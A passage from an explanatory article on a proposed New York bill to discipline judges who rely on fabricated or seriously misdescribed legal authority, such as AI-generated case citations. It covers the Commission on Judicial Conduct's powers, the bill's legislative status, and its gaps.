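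Under the bill described in Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026), "fabricated" would include a seriously false description of a real case if the falsehood could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or somebody's substantial rights. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would investigate. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) notes that the commission is the only body in the state that can publicly admonish a judge or remove one from the bench. The commission could also refer a case to the Assembly for possible impeachment. None of this would reverse the ruling, so the losing party would still have to appeal.

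The bill is not law. It was in the Senate's Rules Committee in November, and Hinchey says she will push for it in the 2027 session. Bills from the current two-year term lapse at the end of December, so she will presumably have to reintroduce it under a new number.

One strength of the bill is that it does not require proof of who or what invented a case. A judge who copied a fictitious case from a lawyer's brief after the other side had warned her, as happened in *H. C. v. Contreras*, would have trouble denying that she was reckless. But the bill covers only legal authority. It would not cover an omitted hospital letter, and it probably would not cover invented allegations like those in Judge Wingate's order, although either can harm a party as much as a fictitious case.

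The commission would have to consider how many fabrications there were, whether they affected the result, whether the judge corrected them promptly, and what verification procedures or training applied. Counting prompt correction in a judge's favour is wise because it gives her a reason to admit a mistake. Considering procedures and training is less reassuring. New York's court employees must complete a training course before they use AI at work, and a judge who had taken the course and followed a checklist could cite both in her defence, even if nobody had measured whether the checklist catches errors.
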